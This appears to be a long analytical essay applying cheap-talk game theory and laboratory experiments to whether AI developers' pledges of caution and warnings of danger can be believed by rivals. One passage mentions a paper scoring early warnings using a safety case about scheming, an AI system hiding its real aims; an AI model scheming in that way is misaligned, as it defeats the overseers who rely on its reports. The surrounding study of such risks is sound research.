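People often know both what someone says and what they have done. In *Words, Deeds and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich showed listeners a speaker's message and previous action, and in one part of the experiment also whether the speaker had lied to the previous opponent. Outcomes improved when all the signals pointed to the same action and got worse when they conflicted. A pledge of caution may therefore help a developer with a record of caution but do little for one whose recent conduct contradicts it.

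### When players are unsure which game they are in

Rivals in AI may not know whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, gave 150 subjects a similar problem. Pairs played 16 rounds together, and in each round both players chose whether to enter a market or stay out. One player knew which game they were playing that round, while the other knew only which game was 70% likely. In some groups, the informed player could send a message first.

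In both games, each player got 4 if both stayed out and 2 if both entered, and a player who stayed out alone got nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone entrant got 6. In the stag hunt, a lone entrant got 3 in one version of the experiment and 1 in the other.

Messages made no significant difference when the lone entrant got 3, but they made a large difference when it got 1. When the uninformed player thought a stag hunt was likely, both players stayed out 85% of the time with messages and 35% without them. When that player thought a prisoner's dilemma was likely, the rates were 68% with messages and 6% without. Informed players used their messages mainly to arrange for both players to stay out, even in rounds when they knew that entering would pay.

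Reducing the lone entrant's payoff from 3 to 1 removed the reason to lie in the stag hunt, since an entrant now did better if the other player entered too. It also made trust less risky. In a known stag hunt, a player now had to be only 40% sure that the other would hold back for holding back to be worthwhile, down from 67%. McDaniel could not separate the two effects. McDaniel also acknowledges that staying with one partner probably made talk more effective, because a lie in one round could hurt the liar in the next. Uninformed players were more likely to respond to a message promising restraint if their partner had told the truth in the previous round.

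### A test of the arms-race model

Khan tested Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race game with 160 subjects at the University of Birmingham, each of whom played only once. A country that armed alone gained 5 points, and one that held back alone lost 11. Each player had a private cost of arming, which was 3 for a tenth of players, 5.1 for another 40%, and either 8 or 9, depending on the session, for the rest. Players with a cost of 3 did better by arming whatever the other player did. Each point was worth 50 pence, and Khan added 14 points to every payoff so that nobody could lose money. In half of the sessions, the two players could write to each other freely for a limited time before choosing whether to arm.

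Without talk, 22 of 40 players armed when the highest cost was 9, and 26 of 40 when it was 8. With talk, 3 of 40 armed in each case.

This is a large effect, but Baliga and Sjöström's mechanism probably did not cause it. Their equilibrium requires the fairly tough players, here those with a cost of 5.1, to say Hawk while everyone else says Dove. With Khan's payoffs, before the extra 14 points are added, a fairly tough player would average about −3.1 by saying Hawk and −2.6 by saying Dove and then arming. Fairly tough players would therefore say Dove instead, and the equilibrium would not hold.

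The players also seem to have trusted one another more than their payoffs justified. By the model's formula, a player with a cost of 5.1 should arm if there is more than a 1 in 60 chance that the other player will. The actual chance was probably higher, because a tenth of players had a cost of 3 and were better off arming whatever the other player did. About 32 of the 80 players who could talk would have had a cost of 5.1, yet only 6 of the 80 armed. Those who didn't arm lost little by it, since most of their partners didn't arm either.

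Khan lowered the highest cost from 9 to 8 to satisfy the multiplier condition, under which everyone should arm if they cannot talk. The change had no statistically significant effect. But it was a weak test, because a player with a cost of 8 who expects everyone with a lower cost, and no one else, to arm is indifferent between arming and not arming. Khan also tested whether a third party's recommendation could provoke players to arm, as another of Baliga and Sjöström's models predicts, and found no statistically significant increase.

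### Which explanations could apply to companies and states?

People may keep unbacked promises because they dislike lying. Charness cites a theoretical result by the economist Sjaak Hurkens, which implies that players in a stag hunt will cooperate successfully if they dislike lying even slightly. In Charness's reversed experiment, a third of the speakers who had already played safe admitted it, although a successful lie would have earned them 10 pesetas, about 7 US cents. In his prisoner's dilemma, however, most speakers broke a written promise to gain 20 to 40 cents.

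Discomfort with lying is unlikely to support promises as well when the stakes are large. If every payoff in a stag hunt is multiplied by a billion, each player needs to be just as sure as before that the other will cooperate, but the discomfort of lying does not grow in proportion. Its effect is weaker still in organisations, because the executive who makes a pledge may not be the person who later breaks it, and lawyers can word the pledge so that nobody has to lie.

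Guilt, unlike a dislike of lying, depends on whether anyone relied on the promise. We can learn little about guilt from Charness's prisoner's dilemma, since speakers who expected to be ignored had no reason to think they were letting anyone down. The Aumann version in Manchester is more informative, because a player who broke a promise to cooperate risked leaving a trusting partner with nothing. Even so, fewer than half cooperated after both players had announced cooperation. A chief executive might feel some guilt towards a competitor, but has stronger obligations to staff and investors, and a head of government has stronger obligations to citizens.

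A message may also work by drawing everyone's attention to one outcome, which economists call a focal point. This doesn't depend on anyone's conscience. Crawford describes an experiment in which the players could not talk but received a public, non-binding suggestion about which of three equally good outcomes to choose. They coordinated 98% of the time with the suggestion and 40% without it. They followed suggestions of worse or unfair outcomes in only 16% to 25% of cases.

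Of these explanations, focal points seem the most likely to apply to companies and states, since a public proposal can give many decision-makers the same expectation. But the proposal has to look fair, and a company that is behind may object to a pace that preserves the leader's advantage. A focal point also only helps people choose between stable outcomes, so it could not keep rivals jointly cautious in a prisoner's dilemma.

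Some cooperation may come from mistakes. Khan's fairly tough players did not act on the small chance of meeting a determined racer, and Charness's listeners trusted the same words much less once the order made the speaker's motive easier to see. Charness suggests that sophisticated players might behave the same way in either order. A government with intelligence analysts, or a company with lawyers, is more likely to ask what a rival would gain by lying. Careful advice could therefore make rivals more cautious, so that they cooperate less and miss the gains that trusting students achieved.

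The number of rivals also matters. Charness cites experiments in which small fixed groups learned to cooperate in games like the stag hunt but large groups did not. In another experiment he cites, cooperation rose with the share of players who spoke. Crawford describes an experiment by Palfrey and Rosenthal in which three players, each with a private cost of contributing to a shared project, announced whether they would contribute. They coordinated very well and persuaded some low-cost players to contribute, despite their incentive to lie.

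AI developers also have reputations, which most of these experiments deliberately removed. Anonymous students who change partners every round cannot punish a liar, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI know who promised what. Reputation could make their pledges more reliable than a student's, provided that a broken pledge becomes visible before the damage is done.

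## When can a rival believe a warning that AI is dangerous?

A developer that pledges to slow down can still change its mind, but nothing it decides later will affect whether its warning about a dangerous capability is true. Sobel therefore separates talk about intentions from talk about private information. A warning has to be self-signaling but doesn't have to be self-committing, because it contains no promise to keep.

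Unlike a believed pledge, a believed warning can also raise the danger that a developer sees in racing, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt or make caution the dominant strategy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high.

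Rivals share an interest in knowing how dangerous AI is, since neither wants to be ruined by a danger it didn't see. But each also gains if the other overestimates the danger and slows down too much. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the charge that public warnings are a way to win the technical race or increase sales. Musk was the main target because he kept developing AI while warning about it. In response, the survey cites the $10 million he gave to keep AI beneficial two years before critics made this argument. The donation suggests that he was worried, but he could still have exaggerated the danger.

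### A speaker who wants a little too much alarm

The standard model of this problem comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Its simplest version fits two AI labs well. The danger, t, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. One lab knows t and sends a message to its rival, which then chooses how far to hold back, from 0 (full speed) to 1 (a complete stop). The rival wants its response to equal t, and loses the square of any difference. The speaker wants a response of t + b, and loses the square of the difference from that. Both know b, the speaker's bias. (The original proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected, but the theorem stands.)

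Suppose b is 0.1 and the rival believes any number the lab reports. A lab that finds a danger of 0.4 will report 0.5, because it wants a response of 0.5. If the rival learns to subtract 0.1, the lab will report 0.6. The rival can't rely on exact numbers, because whatever correction it makes, the lab gains by exaggerating more.

Vaguer messages can remain credible. Suppose the lab says only "low danger" or "high danger", and the rival responds with the middle of the range that each phrase covers. The boundary between the two can't be at 0.5, because the rival would then respond with 0.25 or 0.75. A lab that found a danger of 0.45 would want a response of 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would exaggerate and say "high danger".

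The boundary holds only if a lab exactly on it is indifferent between the two phrases. With a boundary at x, the responses are x/2 and (1 + x)/2. The response the lab wants, x + b, has to lie halfway between them:

x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, so x = 1/2 − 2b

If b is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. "Low danger" then means about 0.15 on average, and "high danger" about 0.65. A lab that finds a danger of 0.2 wants a response of 0.3, so it says "low" because 0.3 is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. A lab that finds 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so it says "high".

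Reassurance is therefore more precise than alarm. "Low danger" covers a range 0.3 wide, while "high danger" covers one 0.7 wide and includes cases in which the danger is below average. The rival's best guess is 0.5 before it hears anything, 0.15 after reassurance and 0.65 after alarm. A competitor that admits the danger is low gives up a chance to slow its rival down, so its reassurance deserves more weight than a warning would.

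Even this crude exchange helps both labs. The rival's average loss falls from 0.083 to 0.031, and the speaker's from 0.093 to 0.041. If the speaker could bind itself to report the exact danger, its loss would be 0.01. A lab with an honest warning would therefore gain from a way to prove it.

### How many degrees of danger can words convey?

The same reasoning works for any number of messages. At every boundary, the response the lab wants is b above the boundary and halfway between the middles of the ranges on either side. For that to be true, each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. If the narrowest of N ranges has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since w has to be above zero, N distinct messages can survive only if:

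b < 1 ÷ (2N(N − 1))

Two messages need a bias below 0.25, three need one below about 0.083, and four need one below about 0.042. The table shows the most informative equilibrium at several values of b, with the square root of the rival's average loss as a measure of its typical error:

| Bias (b) | Most messages that can survive | Boundaries between them | Rival's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
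| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

When the gap between the labs' interests is 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information. Below 0.25, babbling is still possible, as are equilibria with any number of distinct messages up to the maximum for that gap. So labs whose interests are close enough to support five levels of warning might still use only two, or ignore each other's warnings.

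### What the speaker gains when its rival slows

The bias b depends on the speaker's stakes in the race. Suppose the speaker loses K × (a − t)² when the danger is t and the rival holds back by a, because a poorly judged response hurts everyone, but gains g × a, because a slower rival is easier to beat. K is the speaker's loss from the worst possible misjudgment, and g is its gain if the rival stops completely. The speaker wants the rival to hold back by t + g/(2K), so b is g/(2K).

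A warning therefore carries no information if the gain from a complete stop, g, is at least half the loss from the worst misjudgment, K. If K is 1 and g is 0.2, b is 0.1 and the speaker can credibly send two distinct messages. Doubling K to 2 halves b to 0.05, which allows three. A shared fear of catastrophe does not make a pledge of caution self-signaling, but it can make a warning more credible, because a frightened speaker has more to lose if its rival misjudges the danger.

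This result depends on the speaker losing something when its rival is too cautious. That is plausible if a public warning also alarms regulators, customers and investors, who may then restrain the speaker. It is less plausible for a private warning to a competitor. If a lab wants its rival to be as cautious as possible whatever the danger, its messages can't carry any information. The countries in Acharya and Ramsay's model, where talk mostly failed, are close to this case.

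The bias can also be negative. A lab that fears regulation, or doesn't want to advertise a powerful discovery, wants others to underestimate the danger. If b is −0.1, the boundary moves to 0.7, and alarm becomes more precise than reassurance. A rival has to know which way the speaker is biased, and AI companies have reasons for either bias. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) noted that labs had warned of extraordinary danger for years while their business became enormously lucrative. It quoted a New York legislator who said that tech companies have long made one case in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. A company that concedes a danger while lobbying against rules on it is therefore more believable than one that raises the alarm while asking for its competitors to slow down.

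Even a heavily biased lab may be able to say credibly which of two dangers is greater. Sobel describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a speaker can credibly rank several quantities without being able to say how large any of them is. Suppose a lab privately knows the danger from two capabilities, hacking and weapons design, and b is 0.3 for each. It can't say anything informative about either one alone. But if it says that hacking is more dangerous, the rival can respond with a caution level of 2/3 for hacking and 1/3 for weapons design. Lying about the order wouldn't make the rival more cautious in total and would direct more of its caution to the lesser danger, so the lab tells the truth. The rival's average loss falls by a third. The ranking stops being credible if the lab competes harder in one area, because it would then be inclined to name that one.

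### Showing the evidence

Labs can also back a warning with test results. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into cheap talk and "verifiable disclosure", in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose a lab wants to alarm its rival and has proof of how severe a danger is, on a scale from 1 to 4. A lab with a 4 will show it. A rival that sees no proof will then assume the grade is 3 at most, so a lab with a 3 will show its proof too. The same reasoning applies to a lab with a 2, so the rival can conclude that a lab showing no proof has a 1.

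This argument works only if the rival knows that the lab has evidence, and if that evidence settles the question. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove that she plays at least as well as she just did but not that she can't play better. Similarly, a lab can demonstrate that a model is able to break into a computer network, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model is unable to. A lab can therefore use evidence to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas with costless words, reassurance is the more precise message.

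*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies these ideas to two competing labs. Each lab has a private early warning system for detecting risks from its models, and decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to disclose its warning evidence to the other. Because they are racing, each lab suspects the other of inflating the risk, so even true warnings look manipulative. The labs can therefore fail to act together despite strong evidence of imminent danger.

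In the model, a lab that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in the evidence the labs share. Even true results can mislead if the lab chooses which ones to report. Suppose a dangerous AI system sets off an alarm in 50% of tests and a safe one in 5%, and the rival thinks the two equally likely. If the lab chose one test in advance and reports an alarm, the rival should put the chance of danger at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%. If the lab ran 20 independent tests and reports only alarms, even a safe system would set off at least one 64% of the time, so hearing that there was an alarm should raise the rival's estimate to only about 61%. A rival that doesn't know how many tests the lab ran can't tell which figure is right.

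The paper finds that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. One likely reason is that a lab gains little by exaggerating if its rival will soon find out. This is a problem for AI because the lab with the most advanced model is usually the first to see a new danger. A competitor a year behind has nothing to test the claim on, and by the time it does, it needs the warning less. It also knows that slowing down would preserve the leader's advantage.

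The paper also examines how well current early warning systems resist manipulation by labs with a reason to game them. It proposes a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case about scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and scheming is when an AI system hides its real aims. Fixing the scoring method in advance would leave a lab less freedom to choose its most frightening results, but it can't account for tests that the lab never mentions.

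### When a believed warning changes nothing

A rival may believe a warning and still race. The early-warning paper finds what it calls a hysteresis trap (hysteresis means that where a system ends up depends on where it started). Labs set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to trigger coordinated action.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose each lab risks an accident that would cost it 100, and a safety project costs 10 and removes that risk. If only one lab runs a project, it falls behind and loses another 30, while its rival gains 10. A lab then does better with a project if its risk is above 20% when its rival has one, or above 40% when its rival has none. At a risk of 30%, two labs without projects will not start them, at an average cost of 30 each. Two labs that already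 have projects will keep them, at a cost of 10 each. A warning that persuaded both labs that the risk was 30% would therefore not lead them to start projects if neither had one.

Trust in the rival can matter even if nobody doubts the danger. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, describes *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia, in his newsletter *Import AI 468*. Two firms develop a technology that may cause a disaster and permanently end both firms' profits. Both know how the risk depends on how advanced their technology is, so neither needs a warning. But neither knows whether the other is rational and would stop after seeing its rival stop, or would never stop. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster, which eventually happens with probability one. At intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster.

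In that model, better information about a rival can at first make things worse. If a firm can soon see whether its rival has stopped, it loses less by waiting for confirmation, and at intermediate levels of trust this can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early. The equilibrium returns once detection is fast enough.

Proof of danger can also reveal how far ahead the speaker is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that a developer that learns its rival is close to deploying AGI may release an unsafe system first to avoid losing everything. It proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. Without such an agreement, a lab that proves its model is dangerously capable might frighten a competitor into hurrying.

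### If the speaker's conduct matches the warning

A lab that holds back in line with its own warning has less reason to exaggerate. Suppose the lab slows down exactly as far as its rival does, the rival can see this, and K is 1. If the lab loses s per unit of slowing, its bias falls from g/2 to (g − s)/2. With g at 0.2, an s of 0.1 halves the bias to 0.05, so the lab can credibly distinguish three levels of danger instead of two. When s is 0.2, the bias disappears and the lab can report the exact danger. Above that, the lab would rather understate the danger, because raising an alarm would hurt it more than help it. The warning is then a costly signal, and the rival has to be able to observe the slowdown.

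Racing to build AI is weaker evidence against a developer's warning than critics suggest. They reason that a company would not build something it believed could destroy it, but a frightened developer may race because it expects others to. Suppose 70% of frightened developers and 90% of unworried ones would keep racing. If a rival thought a developer equally likely to be frightened or unworried, seeing it race would lower the chance that it was frightened only to 44%, while seeing it hold back would raise the chance to 75%. So a lab that warns while racing hasn't shown that it is lying, though holding back would be stronger evidence that it believes its warning.

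### If several rivals report the same thing

Warnings from several competing labs are more convincing if the labs reached their findings independently. Suppose a lab warns of danger 90% of the time when there is one and 30% of the time when there is not. A listener who initially thought danger was 50% likely should raise that estimate to 75% after one warning, 90% after two independent warnings and 96% after three. But if three labs ran the same test on similar models, or repeated each other's claim, the estimate should stay close to 75%.

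Independent speakers can also keep each other honest. Sobel reports that when two speakers both know the truth, full honesty can be an equilibrium if their biases are small compared with the range of responses open to the listener. Suppose two labs know the danger exactly and each wants a third lab to overestimate it. The third lab could announce that it will act on the lower of their reports. Neither lab then has a reason to lie if the other is honest. Exaggerating gains it nothing, because the third lab ignores the higher figure, and understating the danger makes the third lab less cautious than either of them wants.

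Acting on the lower of two labs' reports fails if the labs can agree on what to say. They would both exaggerate by the same amount, and the listener would learn no more than it would from one biased lab. A joint statement on the dangers of AI has this problem, since its signatories agreed on the wording. Even honest labs will disagree because their tests contain errors, so a listener that always acts on the lower report will tend to underestimate the danger. Having labs commit to their findings before they see one another's results avoids coordinated reports, but the labs may still share a motive to exaggerate. If they would all benefit from the listener slowing down, the most useful report may come from someone who would not.

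## When is a profession of caution pure strategy?

A developer that plans to race may still promise restraint, because it gains if its rival believes the promise. In the earlier stag hunt between two developers who fear catastrophe, a racer gets 40 if its rival holds back and −10 if the rival races, so fooling the rival is worth 50. A developer that holds back gets 50 if its rival also holds back and −30 if the rival races.

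### Why would a racer profess caution?

A developer that is behind probably gains the most from deceiving a rival. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and the one behind has a 20% chance of winning if both go at full speed. If only the leader slows down, that chance might rise to 50%, a gain worth 30. If only the developer behind slows down, the leader's chance might rise from 80% to 95%, a gain worth 15.

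The terms of a proposal can help show whether a developer's caution is sincere. A pause of equal length for everyone preserves the gap between developers, while a ceiling on AI capabilities lets those behind catch up. Rivals therefore have more reason to believe a developer that proposes the arrangement less favorable to it, as when a leader proposes a ceiling or a laggard proposes an equal pause.

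A developer might also profess caution to win rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. Suppose a safety licence costs every developer 10. A large company that earns 100 can pay for it, but three small rivals that earn 8 each have to close. If the large company takes over their customers, it earns 24 more and pays 10 for the licence, for a net gain of 14.

Other pledges are meant for people outside the race. A company that seems responsible may face less strict rules, appeal more to researchers, and seem less likely to investors to face a scandal. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, lists workers, competitors, consumers and regulators among those who interpret what AI developers say, and argues that a statement of ethical commitment can signal ethical intent only if the companies that make such statements reliably behave better than those that don't.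 A racing company wants good recruits as much as a careful one does, so a rival learns nothing from a pledge that both would make to attract them.

### Why would a sincere developer ask for rules?

A company may ask for rules in good faith, and a 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn gives a reason why it would. In their model, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build AGI. The more firms there are, the more each devotes to speed. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by someone else would hurt them anyway. Common rules would reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

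In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a developer can sincerely support rules and still be certain to race without them. Neither developer would keep a promise to hold back, but a binding rule would raise each one's payoff from 5 to 50, so both have good reason to support one. A rival could therefore believe a developer's call for a law that slows everyone down and still be right to ignore its promise to slow down voluntarily.

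A developer that expects to win the race easily would prefer no rule, so support for a rule is some evidence that the speaker does not expect an easy win. The evidence is weaker if the speaker doubts the rule will pass, because then even a confident front-runner can safely support it. It is also weaker if the rule would drive out small rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go more slowly, because its competitors should then slow down too. A firm therefore has a reason to make such a commitment whether or not it means to keep it.

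### How a second listener can keep a speaker honest

Companies usually make their pledges in public, and people other than their rivals react to them. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who knows which of two things is true and talks to two listeners. Each listener chooses a different action depending on which she believes. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each listener's choice.

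If a speaker talks to one listener in private, she can believe him only if, whatever the truth is, he does at least as well by telling it as by lying. If he talks to both listeners at once, only his total gain from the two matters, so a strong reason to be honest with one can outweigh a weaker reason to lie to the other.

Suppose a developer in the stag hunt makes its pledge to a regulator as well as its rival. If the regulator believes the pledge, it will impose limits that hold the developer to it. These limits would lower a careful developer's payoff by 5, since it meant to hold back anyway, and a racer's by a larger amount, L. If the developer instead said it would race, the regulator would leave it alone and its rival would race. A careful developer would then race too and get −10.

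| | What honesty gains from the rival | What honesty gains from the regulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 60 (50 instead of −10) | −5 | 55 |
| Racer | −50 (−10 instead of 40) | L | L − 50 |

The careful developer is willing to pledge caution because it gains overall by doing so. The racer will admit its plans only if the limits would lower its payoff by more than 50. If they would lower it by 70, the racer loses 20 overall by lying, so the rival can believe the pledge. If they would lower it by 30, the racer gains 20 by lying, so the rival learns nothing from the pledge.

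The pledge is still cheap talk, because nobody fines the racer for lying, and it would suffer only because the regulator believed the pledge. Farrell and Gibbons call this case mutual discipline, because the developer would not be honest with either listener in private. Either type of developer would privately tell its rival that it is careful, and even a careful one would privately deny this to the regulator to avoid paying 5. Their example is a firm that wants bond-rating agencies to think it is profitable and its union to think it is not.

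The regulator also has to be likely to act. A racer gains 50 from its rival's trust. If the regulator had only a 60% chance of imposing limits that would reduce the racer's payoff by 70, the racer would expect to lose 42 and would lie. Limits that arrived after the race was over would not deter it either. And the limits have to hurt racers more than careful developers. If they hurt both equally, the pledge would work only if the loss was between 50 and 60, since a careful developer gains 60 from its rival's trust.

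In other cases, a second listener makes a pledge less credible. Many regulators would impose limits on a company they distrusted but not on one they believed. If limits would reduce a racer's payoff by 70, it would gain 120 by lying, 50 from its rival and 70 from the regulator. So a rival should give more weight to "we will hold back, and the law should make us" than to "we will hold back, so no law is needed".

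Investors can also make a pledge more or less credible. If they would sell their shares in a company they thought had given up the race, a racer would find it expensive to pretend. If they would welcome a reputation for safety, a racer would gain from their approval as well as from misleading its rival. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (Foster, 2020) studies costless public gestures by politicians and opens with a line from Franklin Roosevelt's 1932 campaign, "Judge me by the enemies I have made." Similarly, a rival can learn something from whom a pledge is likely to annoy.

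Farrell and Gibbons expect honest talk where the incentives allow it, since an honest speaker can point out that they would have no reason to say the same thing if it were false. But some speakers do best by staying vague. In Farrell and Gibbons's example, a boss has two candidates for one promotion. If he names the winner, the other will leave, but if he says nothing, both may stay.

A developer might similarly want its rival to hold back and its investors to expect a race. Suppose everyone thinks the developer is 70% likely to be careful. Its rival holds back, because it needs to be only two-thirds sure that the developer is careful. Its investors stay, because they would leave only if they were 80% sure. The developer then has nothing to gain by being clear about whether it is careful, and might say it will move "as fast as is safe".

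The laboratory evidence is limited. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that adding a second listener changed what speakers told the first one. Messages also conveyed more information in games with an honest equilibrium than in games where babbling was the only equilibrium.

### Building trust in order to spend it

A developer that has kept its promises so far seems easier to believe. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) models people deciding whether to trust someone whose motives they don't know. That person becomes credible by reliably providing accurate information or useful services. Even an enemy therefore has a reason to behave like a friend for a while, and Sobel describes when the enemy gains by exploiting the reputation.

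Suppose a developer makes one promise a year. Breaking the promise would gain it 5 in the first year, 10 in the second and 50 in the third, and a single breach would end its rivals' trust for good. A racer will keep the first two promises, because if it broke either one it would lose the chance to gain 50 in the third year. After two years its record looks exactly like a careful developer's. Unlike the insincere doves described earlier, who win trust with words alone, this racer also has a good record.

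A kept promise is informative only if a racer would be tempted to break it. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or a racer, and careful developers always keep their word. If racers keep small promises 80% of the time, three kept promises raise the rival's estimate of the chance that the developer is careful from 50% to about 66%. One kept promise that only 20% of racers would keep raises it to about 83% on its own. But the most important promise may be the last one, made when a breakthrough is close and a reputation has little further use.

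People protect their credibility when they expect to need it. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) describes an experiment in which a leader with private information about a joint investment could advise followers to invest, even though investing was often better for the leader than for them. Leaders sometimes gave up advice that might have profited them to stay credible. A developer with many years of dealings ahead might likewise make fewer pledges and keep them.

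Concern for reputation can also distort what a sincere speaker says. *Political Correctness* models repeated costless advice in which some statements lower the adviser's reputation. "Our new model is safe to release" could be such a statement. Suppose a careful developer finds that its model is safe half the time and says so, while a racer always says that its model is safe. A rival that initially thought the two types equally likely would, after hearing "safe", put the chance that the speaker was careful at one in three. A careful developer that needed its rival's trust might then say that its model was not ready even when its tests had found nothing wrong. The rival would correctly conclude that the developer was careful but would overestimate the model's danger.

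### Giving something up on another issue

A speaker can also make a claim more credible by conceding a different one. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2010) models a state that threatens war over two issues. Its opponent thinks there is a 60% chance that the state cares enough about either issue to fight for it. With only one issue, no costless threat could make the opponent more likely to give way, because the state would make the same threat whether or not it meant it.

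With two issues, there is an equilibrium in which a state that cares about only one of them says so. The opponent then becomes certain that the state will fight for that issue, and concedes it. A state that cares about both issues claims both, and so does a state that would fight for neither. The opponent initially thinks there is a 36% chance that the state will go to war unless it gets its way on both issues. After hearing the state claim both, it raises that estimate to 69%.

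Trager's example shows why costless claims can carry information even when some states bluff. A state values peace at 50 if it gets its way on both issues, and war at 20. Losing an issue lowers the value of peace by 35 if the state cares about that issue and by 5 if it doesn't. A state that claims one issue always gets it. If it claims both, the opponent concedes both 64% of the time and neither otherwise.

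- A state that cares about one issue gets 45 by claiming only that one. It would average 39.2 by claiming both, because it would have to fight if the opponent refused.
- A state that cares about neither gets 45 by claiming one and averages 46.4 by claiming both, because it can back down if the opponent refuses.

Pledges of caution can work in a similar way. Suppose two developers compete in cyberattack tools and in automated AI research, and each area is a stag hunt with the payoffs above. The first developer is known to hold back in any area where it is at least two-thirds sure that the second is careful. There is a 40% chance that the second is careful only about attack tools, a 40% chance that it is careful only about automated research, and a 20% chance that it races in both. Without talk, the first developer is only 40% sure in each area, so it races in both.

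Suppose the other developer can say, "We will hold back on attack tools but not on research," or the reverse. If it is careful about attack tools and says so, it gets 50 in that area and −10 in research, a total of 40. If it names research, it gets −10 in attack tools and 40 in research, a total of 30. It tells the truth because a rival's restraint is worth 60 to it where it is careful and 50 where it is not. A racer gets 30 either way, so it may as well choose at random. The known developer then becomes 80% sure that the other is careful in the area it named, and holds back there.

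A developer's promise to hold back in one area while racing in another can carry information only if a promise to hold back in both persuades nobody, because otherwise every developer would promise that. It also fails if one area matters much more than the other, since the developer would then name the area where its rival's restraint was worth most. Even so, a developer that admits it will race somewhere may be easier to believe than one that promises to be careful everywhere.

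### What a third party can do by talking

A developer's rivals also hear from people who do not speak for it. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add an outsider to their model of two countries deciding whether to arm. The outsider knows how much arming would cost country A, but country B does not. The outsider can send a public message before either country chooses, and everyone knows what the outsider wants. A provocateur wants A to arm and a pacifist wants A to hold back, but both want B to hold back.

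In a game like the stag hunt, only the provocateur can affect what happens. A pacifist would always send the calming message, so nobody would learn anything from it. A provocateur speaks out only when A is wavering and would hold back if left alone but arm if it expected B to. B hears the provocation, concludes that A will arm, and usually arms as well. A then arms because it expects B to.

Suppose the costs of arming are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a country gains 2 by arming alone, and it loses 6 if only the other arms. Baliga and Sjöström's formulas then imply that without an outsider, each country arms a third of the time and neither arms in 44% of cases. Adding a provocateur, who speaks out in about 10% of cases, lowers the overall chance that neither arms to 36% and raises the chance that both arm from 11% to 18%.

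The provocateur does harm even when it stays silent. B infers from the silence that A is not wavering, and since a wavering country would have held back, A is now more likely to be set on arming. B arms 35% of the time after silence, up from 33%. Every type of both countries, even the most aggressive, would be better off without the provocateur, because each country wants the other to hold back.

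In a game like chicken, only the pacifist, not the provocateur, has influence. The pacifist's message makes A more likely to back down and B more likely to arm, which helps B and hurts A.

For AI, the outsider might be an investor, an official or an executive who knows what a company's leaders are thinking and announces that the company will never slow down. This should slightly reassure a rival about those leaders, since an outsider has no need to provoke leaders who are already determined to race. Baliga and Sjöström similarly argue that attacks on India by militants whom Pakistan's intelligence service sponsored implied that the service did not think Pakistan's political leaders were bent on conflict. But the AI rival may race anyway because it expects the company's leaders to react.

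Baliga and Sjöström doubt that two countries could simply agree to ignore a provocation. Each would urge the other to stay calm whatever it planned to do itself, so neither could learn the other's intentions from the appeal. A leader who did not respond might also look weak at home. But Khan's experiment, described earlier, found no significant effect from this kind of provocation, so it may affect real people less than the model predicts.

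### Public pledges and private assurances

A developer can often choose between telling its rival something in private and announcing it. In the example with the regulator, a private claim of caution carries no information, because a racer would gain 50 from making it and face no limits. A careful developer would be glad to repeat the claim in public, where it gains 55. If a developer refuses to do so, its rival has good reason to think the developer plans to race.

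Private talk is more useful when a public audience would tempt the speaker to lie. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that heads of state who had to negotiate entirely in public might only posture for voters at home. Likewise, a chief executive might admit to a competitor that a project was in trouble, but not in front of investors. Farrell and Gibbons leave open what a listener should conclude when someone says in private what he could have said in public.

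Publicity also creates a record. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026) models two groups whose members meet in a stag hunt, generation after generation. Some groups always choose conflict, and each person remembers only one past encounter, sometimes incorrectly. A person can send the other side a costly message of reassurance. In private, these messages can prevent some conflicts from starting, but they don't shorten a conflict that has begun. It ends only when someone mistakes a hostile act for a peaceful one. If that happens 5% of the time, a conflict lasts 20 rounds on average.

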